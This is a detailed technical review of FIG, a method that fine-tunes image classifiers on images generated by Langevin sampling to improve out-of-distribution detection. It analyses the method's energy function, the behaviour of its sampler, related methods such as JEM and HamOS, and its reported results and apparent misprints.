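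Zhao and colleagues report that ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN had an average confidence close to 1 on the samples FIG generated at the start of fine-tuning.

The sum of the logits again offers an explanation. If two logits add up to zero, they must be a and −a, so a classifier cannot output 5 and 5. FIG's rescaled energy becomes

Ê = −(a/5)[exp(a/5) − exp(−a/5)],

which falls steadily as a moves away from zero, while confidence rises. In this special case, lower energy always means higher confidence. The false inequality in step 4 also holds when the logits sum to zero, because log h is then at least log C. The entropy penalty does not disturb this, since its gradients with respect to the logits also add up to zero.

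With more than two classes, the match is no longer exact. Here are three possible outputs of a ten-class classifier, each with logits that add up to zero:

| Logits | Confidence | FIG's rescaled energy |
|---|---|---|
| One at 9, nine at −1 | 0.9996 | −9.4 |
| Two at 9, eight at −2.25 | 0.50 | −19.5 |
| One at 12, nine at −1.33 | nearly 1 | −24.6 |

The tied output in the second row has a lower energy than the confident one in the first, but raising a single logit to 12 lowers the energy even further. Trained networks probably reach an output with one very high logit more easily than a tied one, because training on each image raises one logit and lowers the rest.

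The energy also has a steeper slope for whichever class is already ahead. If two positive logits are 3 and 1, raising the larger one lowers the rescaled energy about four times as fast as raising the smaller one by the same amount. With logits of 9 and 3, the ratio is about eight. A small lead in random noise therefore tends to grow.

FIG's energy is also much more sensitive to the logits than the target density is. If the other logits stay the same, raising one from 15 to 20 multiplies FIG's density by about exp(157), whereas the target density varies by less than a factor of two over all possible outputs of a ten-class classifier. So the flawed derivation probably produced a more useful search than an exact one would have. A simpler energy, such as minus the largest logit, might work just as well, but Zhao and colleagues do not compare FIG's energy with one.

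### Are the samples out of distribution?

Classifiers are confident on images like their training data, so high confidence alone does not show that a sample is OOD. Under the target density, a clear photograph of a dog is as likely as a nonsense image that the classifier confidently labels "dog". Zhao and colleagues assume that most samples are OOD because ID images come from a limited set of classes while generated samples are diverse. They also argue that the samples are "almost OOD" because they need not follow the training distribution, but this shows only that the samples could be OOD.

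A better argument is that recognisable photographs make up a tiny share of all possible pixel combinations. A search that starts from noise can stop at any pattern that produces a large logit, even if the pattern doesn't resemble a real object.

Grathwohl and colleagues' experiments support this. They started from noise and changed the pixels until a classifier gave the label "car" a probability above 0.9. The result was still unstructured noise when they used an ordinary classifier, but had visible features of cars when they used JEM. FIG begins with an ordinary classifier, so its first samples are very likely to be OOD.

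Zhao and colleagues also plotted the features of test images and generated samples in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar inputs close together, showing only those with a confidence above 0.9. Samples from the original classifier lay apart from the known classes, while those from the fine-tuned classifier lay among them. They conclude that the later samples tend to be ID. However, feature collapse could produce the same pattern, since a network can map an unfamiliar image to the features of a familiar class. If the later samples really are ID, the penalty increasingly falls on images the classifier should classify confidently.

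The reported energies are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues say that generated samples should have high energy by design, and report that these samples had higher energy than the training images. But FIG's density is highest where the energy is lowest, so its sampler should move towards low energy. Taken at face value, the result means that a typical training image is more likely under FIG's density than a typical generated sample.

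This could happen even if the sampler worked correctly. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units from it because there is far more volume at that distance. FIG's density could likewise be highest on real images even if most samples from it are nonsense. The sampler could also have stopped before reaching the lowest energies.

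The published pictures of generated samples fit the view that the samples change during fine-tuning. For a classifier of house numbers, samples labelled "6" were irregular before fine-tuning, but afterwards contained dark lines that formed a blurry 6. For CIFAR-10, samples labelled "dog" mainly gained more dark regions. Zhao and colleagues ran the sampler for 10,000 steps to make these pictures, but report that confidence can converge within 10 to 100. The samples used in fine-tuning are therefore probably closer to noise than the ones pictured.

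## Drawing samples with Langevin dynamics

FIG's energy function gives every possible image a density, but fine-tuning needs images drawn from that density. Drawing them directly would require computing the normalising constant Z, which is practically impossible for images.

Langevin dynamics starts from an arbitrary image and changes it in small steps. Each step uses only the gradient of log p(x), which is −∇E(x) and does not involve Z.

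### The Langevin update

With a step size of ε, the update is

x_{t+1} = x_t − (ε/2)∇E(x_t) + z_t,

where z_t is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance ε, drawn separately for each pixel value. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the nearest minimum.

The long-run distribution exp(−E)/Z can be derived in one dimension by following many such chains, with density p(x), as they take very small steps. The gradient term carries chains past x at a rate of −½E′(x)p(x), and the noise spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones at a rate of −½p′(x). The density stops changing when these two flows cancel, which gives p′(x)/p(x) = −E′(x), so p(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)). If the gradient has coefficient a and the noise has variance s², the same calculation gives a density proportional to exp(−2aE/s²), so the distribution depends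 on the ratio a/s².

For E = x²/2, the target is a standard Gaussian with variance 1. With ε = 0.1, the update is x_{t+1} = 0.95x_t + z_t, where z_t is noise with variance 0.1. The variance V of the chain settles where V = 0.95²V + 0.1, which gives V = 0.1/0.0975, or about 1.03. The error comes from the step size, since in general V = 1/(1 − ε/4), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The starting point also affects the samples until the chain has run long enough. If the chain starts at x = 10, its average position is still 6.0 after 10 steps and 0.06 after 100.

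Two standard methods remove the step-size error. The first treats each update as a proposal and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the ratio of densities, from which Z cancels. The second shrinks the steps over time. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Welling and Teh (2011) require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the chain can reach any region, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the errors vanish. They call their convergence argument "an intuitive argument"; a rigorous proof came later. Many users skip both corrections and keep the step size constant, as Brosse, Moulines and Durmus observe in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018).

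### FIG's sampler

Zhao and colleagues cite Welling and Teh's result, but their sampler departs from it in several ways:

1. Draw every pixel value uniformly between −1 and 1, the range of the normalised training images.
2. Compute the gradient of the rescaled energy with respect to each value, and keep only its sign.
3. Move each value by ε/2 in the direction that lowers the energy, and add Gaussian noise of variance ε. At the start, ε is 0.1.
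4. Clip any value outside the range back to −1 or 1.
5. Repeat until the classifier's confidence stops changing, multiplying ε by 0.9 after every 100 steps.

Taking the sign of the gradient prevents the exploding gradients that FIG's energy would otherwise produce. The energy's slope with respect to a single logit is about −0.09 when the logit is 1 and −54 when it is 20, so no fixed multiple of the gradient would work for both.

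However, taking the sign also changes the distribution being sampled, so FIG's samples would not follow its stated density even if the sampler ran forever. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient x becomes sign(x), which is the gradient of |x|. The chain therefore samples from the Laplace distribution, exp(−|x|), and its variance approaches 2 rather than 1 as the steps shrink. Energies of x⁴ or 100x² would give the same chain. With many pixels, the signs are generally not the gradient of any energy, and the long-run distribution has no simple formula.

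In each early step, the gradient moves a pixel value by 0.05 and the noise typically moves it by 0.32, the square root of 0.1. If the gradient's direction stays the same, its total movement over n steps grows in proportion to n, while the noise's grows only in proportion to √n. Without clipping, the two would be equal after about 40 steps, when 0.05n = 0.32√n. After ten steps, noise alone typically displaces a value by about 1, half the width of the range, so little of the starting image survives.

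Noise dominates the movement of any single pixel. Grathwohl and colleagues warn that, with the correct ratio of step size to noise, the noise overtakes the gradient once the steps are large enough to be useful. But the classifier responds to all the pixels together. Suppose the energy is equally steep in all 3,072 values. To first order, gradient moves of 0.05 per value lower the energy by 3,072 × 0.05, or 154, times that slope. Random moves of about 0.32 per value largely cancel, and change it by about √3,072 × 0.32, or 17.5, times the slope. The gradient therefore has nearly nine times the effect of the noise on the energy, which may be why confidence can settle so quickly. This is a rough estimate, since noise this large also changes the gradient from one step to the next.

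Clipping keeps the images valid, but with noise alone it would leave roughly a fifth of the pixel values at exactly −1 or 1. Even a pixel that the gradient always pushes upwards does not stay at 1. With very small steps, its long-run density would be proportional to exp(x) between −1 and 1, which has a mean of 0.31.

The decay breaks Welling and Teh's first condition. The first 100 steps contribute 100 × 0.1 = 10 to the sum of the step sizes, the next 100 contribute 9, and so on, for a total of 100 rather than infinity. The convergence theorem would therefore not apply even if the gradient were unchanged. Welling and Teh suggest a slower, polynomial decay. The finite total barely limits distance, since it still allows the gradient to move a pixel by 50 in a range only 2 wide. It matters more when a chain has to escape one low-energy region and find another.

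The decay hardly matters in fine-tuning, because Zhao and colleagues find that confidence can settle within 10 to 100 steps, before the first reduction. It does affect the 10,000-step runs that produced their published pictures. By the end of such a run, ε is about 0.000003, and a step moves a pixel by 0.0000015 through the gradient and 0.0017 through noise, so the image barely changes even if the chain has not converged.

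Stable confidence does not show that the samples follow the target distribution. A chain could reach a confidence of 0.999 in the first suitable region it finds and stay there, even if most of the target's probability lies elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues accept this, as they consider full convergence impossible, and also unnecessary because only confident samples need correcting.

### A noisy search for confident inputs

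In practice, FIG's sampler is a noisy search for low-energy inputs, on which the classifier is usually highly confident. It closely resembles projected gradient ascent, the usual way to find adversarial examples. That method repeatedly moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises some objective, then clips the result to an allowed range. If the objective is minus FIG's energy, its steps are the same as FIG's but without the noise. ACET's search near smoothed noise also works this way, but with a much smaller allowed range.

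| Sampler | Gradient part of a step | Standard deviation of noise | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics | (ε/2) × gradient | √ε | Unlimited |
| FIG, early steps | 0.05 × sign of gradient | 0.32 | 10 to 100 |
| JEM | 1 × gradient | 0.01 | 20 or 40 per training update |
| Projected gradient ascent | Fixed amount × sign of gradient | None | Usually tens |

Zhao and colleagues say Langevin dynamics differs significantly from projected gradient descent because it finds a local optimum, while projected gradient descent finds a saddle point of a min-max problem. This compares different parts of the two procedures. In adversarial training, projected gradient descent also searches for a local optimum over inputs, and the min-max problem arises only because the network is then trained against the result. Fine-tuning in FIG also trains the network against the generated samples.

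The noise may still be useful. FIG adds fresh noise at every step, including the last, so a sample can end with high confidence only if that confidence survives random changes of about 0.32 per pixel. This favours broad regions of false confidence over the narrow ones that a noiseless search can find. Noise seems to matter less in energy-based models. *JEM++* (2021) cites earlier work that found the noise term unimportant, although a small amount appeared to improve the images.

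JEM greatly reduces the noise. Its gradient coefficient is 1 and its noise variance is 0.0001, so by the formula above it nominally samples from exp(−20,000E) instead of exp(−E). Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler, but it still generates recognisable images.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* replaces JEM's Langevin sampling with projected gradient descent. Knopov gives its Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10 as about 9, compared with 38.4 for JEM. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The training objective also changed, so the new sampler may not account for all of the improvement, but the result shows that a classifier can learn to generate good images without Langevin noise.

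### Replay buffers

Training JEM requires samples that represent its whole density, so a chain cannot stop at the first confident image. Long chains take a lot of computation because each Langevin step requires about as much as one training update of an ordinary classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues found that chains started from fresh noise needed at least 80 steps per update for reasonably stable training.

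A replay buffer spreads a long chain over many training updates. *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) stores past samples, starts 95% of chains from them and the rest from uniform noise, and returns the results to the buffer. A chain therefore lasts 20 rounds on average. At 20 steps per round, that is 400 steps, although each update runs only 20.

The network keeps changing while a chain waits in the buffer. Knopov's replication of JEM used a buffer of 10,000 samples and batches of 64, so training returned to a given sample about once every 156 updates. A sample stayed in the buffer for an average of about four passes through the training data. Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that their model had learned, as a side effect, to associate a chain's age with a class, so young chains almost always looked like frogs and old ones like cars.

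As further safeguards, Du and Mordatch added spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer's output can change with its input, and a weak penalty that keeps energies from drifting to extreme values.

FIG could also use a buffer, but it has less need for one. It starts every chain from noise and is meant to find the current classifier's mistakes, whereas a stored sample reflects mistakes that fine-tuning may already have corrected. Fresh starts also provide variety, but a low-energy region that attracts chains from a wider area will collect more of them. Du and Mordatch's claim that a uniform start makes every low-energy region equally likely to be visited is therefore too strong.

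### Instability when training JEM

Training by sampling often fails. Grathwohl and colleagues report that the buffer occasionally supplies a sample with a higher energy than random noise. The gradient from that sample can be orders of magnitude larger than those from other samples, and a single update can then ruin the model. They tried clipping gradients, clipping energies and ignoring unusual samples, but none of these solved the problem without hurting performance. Lowering the learning rate or taking more sampling steps helped but slowed training. Usually they restarted from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed.

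Later users had similar trouble. In the experiments for *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (2023), only about half of JEM training runs finished. Knopov used 40 sampling steps from the start, the setting that had stabilised Grathwohl and colleagues' late-stage runs, but all four runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132.

The collapses were sudden. After the first epoch, the gradient norm never exceeded 31.8 in normal training, but it reached 75,000 and 84,100 in the two runs with a record of the collapse. Accuracy fell from over 90% to between 12% and 24%. The average energy of generated samples jumped from about −0.3 to 37 or 38, while that of real images rose only to 0.6 or 1.0. This pattern fits the theory that a bad buffer sample caused the collapses, but Knopov did not keep the records needed to identify one.

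Two of these runs used a predictor-corrector sampler, which alternates a deterministic step with a noisy one, but it brought no clear benefit. When Knopov refined images with each sampler before scoring them, the AUROC values differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The images that the predictor-corrector sampler generated from noise were slightly worse. The theory behind such samplers assumes that the noise shrinks during the run, but JEM's noise is constant.

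FIG should be much less prone to this kind of collapse. JEM's loss includes the energy of each sample, which has no upper limit, whereas FIG's loss includes only the entropy, which lies between zero and log C. A sample with extreme energy therefore cannot produce an extreme penalty in FIG. FIG also starts from a trained classifier and does not have to learn a density.

### Sampling features instead of pixels

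Langevin chains are difficult to run in pixel space. In *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (2020), Che, Zhang and colleagues call this impractical for their model because pixel space has so many dimensions and a chain would take too long to explore them. They instead run Langevin dynamics on the random inputs of a trained GAN generator. Doing the same for FIG would bring back the extra network it was designed to avoid.

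*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) introduces HamOS, which maps the classifier's features onto a sphere of radius 1 and samples outliers there, without producing images.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats each sample as a ball rolling over the energy surface U. In each round it draws a random momentum q, follows the motion for several small steps, and accepts the new position with a probability based on the change in U + ‖q‖²/2. Exact motion would leave this total unchanged, so the method can move a sample far in one round and still accept almost every move. Langevin dynamics explores the surface more slowly because it draws new noise at every step.

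HamOS generates outliers as follows:

1. Start midway between the centres of two neighbouring classes.
2. Set the target density at a point to its average distance from the two classes, measured to the k-th nearest training example in each.
3. Run several rounds of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and keep the position after each.
4. Reject a move if the new point is much more typical of a known class than the starting point was.

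Like FIG, HamOS uses samples from before the chain converges. Li and Zhang want outliers at various distances from the known classes, and the early part of a chain provides them. The target distribution also favours distant points only weakly. No two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart, and a point at an average distance of 1.4 is only twice as likely as one at 0.7. The starting point and the number of rounds therefore probably affect the outliers more than the target does.

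The table shows average results on five sets of out-of-distribution images, with nearest-neighbour distance as the detection score. CIDER is a training loss that pulls features of the same class together and pushes classes apart. HamOS also uses this loss, so comparing it with CIDER alone is the best way to see what the outliers add.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
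|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.86 | 95.17 | 56.96 | 76.69 |
| CIDER | 16.28 | 93.98 | 49.64 | 75.09 |
| HamOS | 10.48 | 94.67 | 46.68 | 76.12 |

On ImageNet, the improvement over CIDER was smaller, from 46.31% to 44.59%. Other variants of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also worked well, and Li and Zhang conclude that the distance-based target matters most.

As printed, the loss rewards uneven class probabilities on the outliers, which is the opposite of a uniform target, so its sign may be a misprint. Unlike generated images, feature outliers cannot directly correct feature collapse, because they never pass through the earlier layers that cause it.

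Another option is Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a group of samples together. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) describes how it can replace the Markov chain when training energy-based models. The samples move towards high density but also repel one another. FIG has no such repulsion, so only random starts and noise keep its samples from being alike.

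### Sampling speed

With a ResNet18 classifier, FIG generates 556 images per second at 32 × 32 pixels and 222 at 224 × 224. The larger images have 49 times as many pixels but take only 2.5 times as long to generate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the early stopping rule. Network design may also contribute, because versions of ResNet18 for large images usually shrink them in the first layers, and versions for small images often skip this step.

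By default, FIG generates one sample for every ten training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so FIG generates 5,000 samples per epoch, which takes about nine seconds at the reported speed. Each sample takes 10 to 100 steps, so sampling adds 1 to 10 gradient computations per training image. JEM generates one sample for every real image in a batch and adds at least 20 gradient computations per training image.

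## Fine-tuning with generated samples: the procedure and its results

Fine-tuning has to lower the classifier's confidence on images that the sampler finds it labels too confidently, without harming its other predictions. *Revealing Distributional Vulnerability of Explicit Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2021) described a first version of the procedure. The journal version (Zhao et al., 2022) keeps the training loop but changes several settings and many of the tests. Zhao's thesis gives the same main results as the journal version, except on one dataset.

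### The training loop

FIG starts from a classifier that has already gone through 200 epochs of ordinary training, during which the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.001. Fine-tuning continues at 0.001 and repeats these steps until the classifier converges:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Run the Langevin sampler on the current classifier to generate one image for every ten training images. For a batch of 128, the size used in ordinary training, that makes about 13.
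3. Calculate the loss, which is the average cross-entropy on the training images minus the average entropy on the generated images.
4. Update the classifier's parameters with one gradient step.
5. Return to step 1. The updated logits define a new energy, so the next images come from a new generator.

The generated images stay fixed during step 4. The update changes the classifier's predictions for them but does not backpropagate through the sampler's steps, which would take far more memory and time.

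At the start of fine-tuning, the confidence penalty has much more room to improve than cross-entropy, which Zhao and colleagues expect to dominate the loss and so protect accuracy. Cross-entropy is already close to zero on most training images, whereas flattening a ten-class classifier's probabilities on a confidently labelled generated image would raise the entropy from almost zero to 2.30. Cross-entropy acts more as a limit on fine-tuning, because it rises as soon as an update makes predictions on the training images worse.

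Fine-tuning worked even though the entropy penalty has a weak gradient on confident predictions. For a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on newly generated images fell from nearly 1 to about 0.1, the lowest possible value, within 200 iterations, while confidence on training images stayed high. If each iteration is one batch of 128, the classifier had seen only about half of the training set by then.

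The classifier may still make confident mistakes after fine-tuning. The curve measures confidence with the same kind of short search that fine-tuning trains against, and a longer search, like the one Hein and colleagues used to test ACET, might find more of them. Even after 1,000 iterations of FIG, some of the 1,000 images that Zhao and colleagues drew from the classifier still had a confidence above 0.9.

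### How long to search and how many images to add

The first version of FIG set a maximum number of sampling steps. Zhao and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 35 with four networks trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved with longer searches and levelled off at 20 to 30 steps. A sample after one step is still almost pure noise, so the improvement suggests that the search itself contributes to the result.

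AUROC also varied with the number of generated images, rising until that number reached about 10% of the training images and declining after that. The proposed explanation is that a larger set of generated images contains more ID images, which bias the gradient.

That explanation does not fit their loss, which averages the penalty over the generated images. If a fifth of all generated images are ID, a set of 13 contains about 2.6 ID images and a set of 128 contains about 26, but they account for a fifth of the penalty in both cases. Adding images makes the estimate of the average less noisy but does not change its expected value.

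The less noisy gradient might itself cause the decline. With 128 generated images instead of 13, random variation in the gradient is about a third as large, so fine-tuning may correct the classifier's obvious mistakes sooner. The sampler would then produce images that resemble the training data for more of the fine-tuning. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations by the mean and spread of the current batch, might also be the cause. If training and generated images pass through the network together, generated images make up 9% of the batch at a share of 10%, but half of it at a share of 100%. The batch statistics during fine-tuning would then differ from those of ordinary photographs. Separate experiments would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

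Very few generated images are enough. The first version used a share of 1%, or about one generated image per batch of 128, and raised the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 on its ten test sets from 91.9% to 96.2%. The later default of 10% is not entirely independent of the main results, because Zhao compared the shares on the same OOD images that appear in the main tables.

### Frozen, borrowed and untrained generators

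Zhao and colleagues tested FIG's assumption that the outliers should come from the classifier in its current state. They kept the fine-tuning loss the same and changed only the network that supplied the generated images.

Their first replacement, a frozen copy of the original classifier, worked less well than a generator that changes with the classifier. This makes sense, since a frozen copy keeps producing images based on the original classifier's mistakes, and training on them helps little once the classifier has corrected those mistakes.

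They then used images generated from a frozen classifier with a different architecture. Detection generally got worse, which they consider evidence that each network has its own blind spots. However, the classifiers with other architectures were always frozen when they generated images, so the fair comparison is with a frozen copy of the same architecture, not with standard FIG. Fine-tuning two networks side by side and exchanging their newest images would show the effect of architecture alone.

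Zhao's thesis reports results for all 24 combinations of four classifiers and six kinds of generator. The change in AUROC ranged from −2.59% to +4.04%. AUROC fell in five combinations, rose by less than 1% in eight, and rose by 1.38% or more in eleven. Eight of the 24 combinations used a pretrained generator with the classifier's own architecture. At least three of the eleven larger gains therefore came from generators that had a different architecture or were trained from scratch, so the blind spots overlap to some extent.

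The labels of the generated images also suggest some overlap between networks. Zhao counted how often each network assigned its generated images to each class. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers, the most frequent label was "cat" for ResNet18 and DenseNet100, "truck" for VGG19 and "bird" for ShuffleNetV2. For all four SVHN (house number) classifiers, the most frequent label was "1", with 21% to 25% of the images, followed by "2". These are also the two most common digits in the SVHN training set, whereas CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class. So the training data seem to determine some of a classifier's blind spots regardless of its architecture, although two networks could still give the same label to different images.

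In the last test, Zhao and colleagues applied FIG to a randomly initialised classifier for the full 200 epochs. This worked less well than fine-tuning a trained classifier. They suggest that a capable classifier makes a more reliable generator, which is plausible, since the logits of an untrained network carry no information about the classes. But in this test they also refreshed the generator every epoch instead of every batch. With CIFAR-10 and batches of 128, an epoch contains 391 updates, so most of the penalised images would have come from an out-of-date generator.

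### Detection results

The main experiments cover four convolutional architectures and four ID datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 100 classes. For the first three, the OOD images come from LSUN (scenes), TinyImageNet, Caltech256 (objects in 256 categories) and COCO (everyday scenes with several objects). These images are mostly larger than 32 × 32 pixels, so Zhao and colleagues made two test sets from each source, one by shrinking the images to that size and one by cropping a random piece of that size, for eight test sets in total.

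The table shows the average AUROC over these eight sets before and after fine-tuning, with plain confidence as the detection score.

| Network | Trained on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92.1 → 98.5 | 91.2 → 95.0 | 82.6 → 89.3 |
| VGG19 | 92.0 → 98.1 | 88.2 → 92.2 | 76.1 → 82.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.7 → 98.8 | 88.7 → 92.1 | 74.4 → 81.4 |
| DenseNet100 | 91.3 → 97.6 | 90.8 → 94.9 | 83.0 → 93.1 |

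All twelve classifiers improved, by an average of 5.2 points for SVHN, 3.8 for CIFAR-10 and 7.6 for CIFAR-100. Zhao also applied four other detection scores to the same classifiers, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. Fine-tuning raised AUROC in all 60 combinations of classifier and score. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, ODIN rose from 92.3% to 95.8% and the Mahalanobis score from 91.5% to 94.3%. The benefit therefore extends beyond the softmax probabilities that the penalty flattens. The tables have no error bars, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

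On Mini-ImageNet, FIG reached 84.4% in the journal version, compared with 81.4% for the best competing method. The OOD images in that version were flowers, textures and Caltech256 objects. The thesis used different test images and reports 89.2% for FIG, compared with 86.9%. FIG had the highest AUROC on all six of the thesis's test sets, though its lead on resized CIFAR-10 images was only 0.1 points.

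### How much of the gain comes from the generated images

The most informative comparison keeps the same fine-tuning algorithm but replaces FIG's images with Gaussian noise, so any difference in results should come from the images. Fine-tuning on noise produced most of FIG's gain for classifiers trained on SVHN but none of it for those trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the whole improvement came from FIG's search.

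The results for individual test sets are much less even than the averages. These are the AUROC values for ResNet18:

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, FIG | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, FIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 92.8 | 99.0 | 83.6 | 93.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 95.0 | 98.9 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 91.9 | 99.0 | 82.9 | 97.1 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 93.2 | 95.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
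| Caltech256, resized | 86.9 | 88.0 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Caltech256, cropped | 93.0 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| COCO, resized | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.4 | 84.1 |
| COCO, cropped | 92.7 | 94.5 | 83.2 | 93.4 |

For CIFAR-10, FIG outperforms noise by 6 to 7 points on resized LSUN and TinyImageNet but by only 1.1 on resized Caltech256. Resized LSUN and TinyImageNet together account for about half of FIG's total lead for CIFAR-10 and about 42% for CIFAR-100.

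The contrast is clearest with the CIFAR-100 classifier, where FIG beats noise by 10.2 points on resized LSUN but loses by 0.4 on cropped LSUN. Both sets come from the same collection of scenes, so the way the images were prepared matters a great deal.

One possible reason is that shrinking a photograph by skipping pixels, without first smoothing it, turns fine detail into jagged edges and speckle. FIG's images begin as random pixels, so penalising confidence on them may also lower the classifier's confidence on images with this kind of texture. The classifier would then be detecting how the photograph was prepared, which is of little use in a system that has to recognise new objects.

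Resizing can't explain all of the results, because the CIFAR-100 classifier gained more on cropped COCO images (10.2 points) than on resized ones (6.7), and its two gains on Caltech256 were equal. Different software may have produced the sets, since researchers commonly reuse the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files that Liang and colleagues prepared for ODIN. Cropping also changes the content, because a small piece of a room may show only a blank wall. Shrinking all four sources with the same smoothing filter and repeating the test would show how much the traces of resizing matter. Without the two suspect sets, FIG still beats noise by an average of 2.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for CIFAR-100.

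Using COCO images as OOD inputs causes another problem, because COCO's categories cover eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, dogs, horses, boats and trucks). The experiments treat every COCO image as OOD, so a CIFAR-10 classifier that confidently and correctly recognises a horse in one of them is counted as wrong.

### Comparison with rival methods

DeConf-C, the strongest rival overall, uses no outliers. It changes how the classifier calculates its class scores and, like ODIN, slightly alters each test image. FIG's average AUROC was higher than DeConf-C's for eleven of the twelve classifiers and equal for the other, but the mean difference was only 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, FIG improved on ordinary training by 7.6 points and DeConf-C by 6.4, so much of FIG's improvement is available without generating images.

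Mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images and their labels, scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, slightly above FIG's 92.2%. Mixup did worse than ordinary training with the other three networks, so the VGG19 result looks like an exception.

Two results for the joint GAN of Lee and colleagues with the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 are probably misprints. The table also shows this GAN beating FIG on resized Caltech256 (92.9% to 88.0%) and resized COCO (91.7% to 90.5%), but in the first version of the paper, 92.9% and 91.7% are the GAN's results on *cropped* Caltech256 and COCO. For the other three networks, the GAN's results on these cropped sets are the same in both versions of the paper.

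If the later table swaps the cropped and resized figures for ResNet18, the GAN's resized results are 84.3% and 85.2%, and FIG performs best on all four sets. But the table gives the same two figures for the GAN's resized results with VGG19, so someone may have copied them from one column to the other, and the correct values are uncertain. A copying error could also change the GAN's average, which a swap would not.

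### The cost in accuracy

The journal version makes it hard to see how fine-tuning affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues combine accuracy and AUROC in a harmonic mean, which is 2ab/(a + b) for two numbers a and b. Both numbers are well above 50, so their harmonic mean should be too, but all the printed values are below 50. Zhao and colleagues must have left out the factor of 2.

The formula ab/(a + b) lets one calculate the accuracy from the printed mean and the AUROC. The CIFAR-10 classifier has a printed mean of 46.6 before fine-tuning. If the classifier is ResNet18, its AUROC is 91.2, so its accuracy is 46.6 × 91.2 / (91.2 − 46.6), or 95.3%. The table does not name the network, but this accuracy is normal for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC of all four networks would instead give 97.0%, which is implausibly high for this group.

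The same calculation gives these results for the other methods:

| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 95.3 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 91.7 | 95.2 | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Mixup | 89.2 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial examples | 90.5 | 89.1 | 81.0 | 64.5 |
| Joint GAN | 90.1 | 93.2 | 83.1 | 73.1 |
| DeConf-C | 92.6 | 94.6 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
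| FIG | 95.0 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 76.5 |

Rounding in the published figures makes each recovered accuracy uncertain by up to about 0.3 points, so FIG's loss of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 could be zero. Its loss of 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 is too large to come from rounding alone, but it is small next to the 6.7-point gain in AUROC. If the table does describe ResNet18, FIG leads DeConf-C on CIFAR-100 by 2.0 points in accuracy but only 0.6 in AUROC.

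The adversarial method alters training images to make the classifier misclassify them, then trains on the results. This lowered accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 13 on CIFAR-100. Starting from training images may be part of the reason. FIG also follows the classifier's gradients, but it starts from noise, so its images probably overlap much less with the known classes. The two methods also use different training targets, which may contribute to the difference in accuracy.

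FIG's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet can't be recovered reliably, because the journal version and the thesis report the same mean of 40.0 but different AUROC values. An AUROC of 84.4% would imply an accuracy of 76.0%, while 89.2% would imply 72.5%.

### Missing tests and replication

None of the CIFAR experiments tests near OOD detection in its usual form, with a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 images or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues also do not compare FIG with ACET, the earlier method most like it, or with the outlier exposure of Hendrycks and colleagues, which trains on real images. Comparing FIG with ACET would show whether searching the whole pixel range helps more than searching a limited neighbourhood around smoothed noise.

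The journal version also leaves out a test on which FIG had done badly. In the first version, Zhao and colleagues used house numbers as OOD images for CIFAR-10 classifiers, which is one of the most common tests of far OOD detection. They obtained these AUROC values:

| Network | Gaussian noise | Mixup | Joint GAN | FIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 80.3 | 93.4 |
| VGG19 | 84.8 | 91.9 | 85.3 | 76.8 |
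| ShuffleNetV2 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 87.9 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 81.2 |

FIG was the best of these methods with two networks and the worst with the other two. Its average of 83.7% was the lowest of all six methods in the experiment. The first version reports that FIG does not improve CIFAR-10 classifiers' detection of house numbers, and suggests that better detection of most kinds of OOD image comes with worse detection of some others. The later settings might give better results, since they use ten times as many generated images and run the search until confidence settles.

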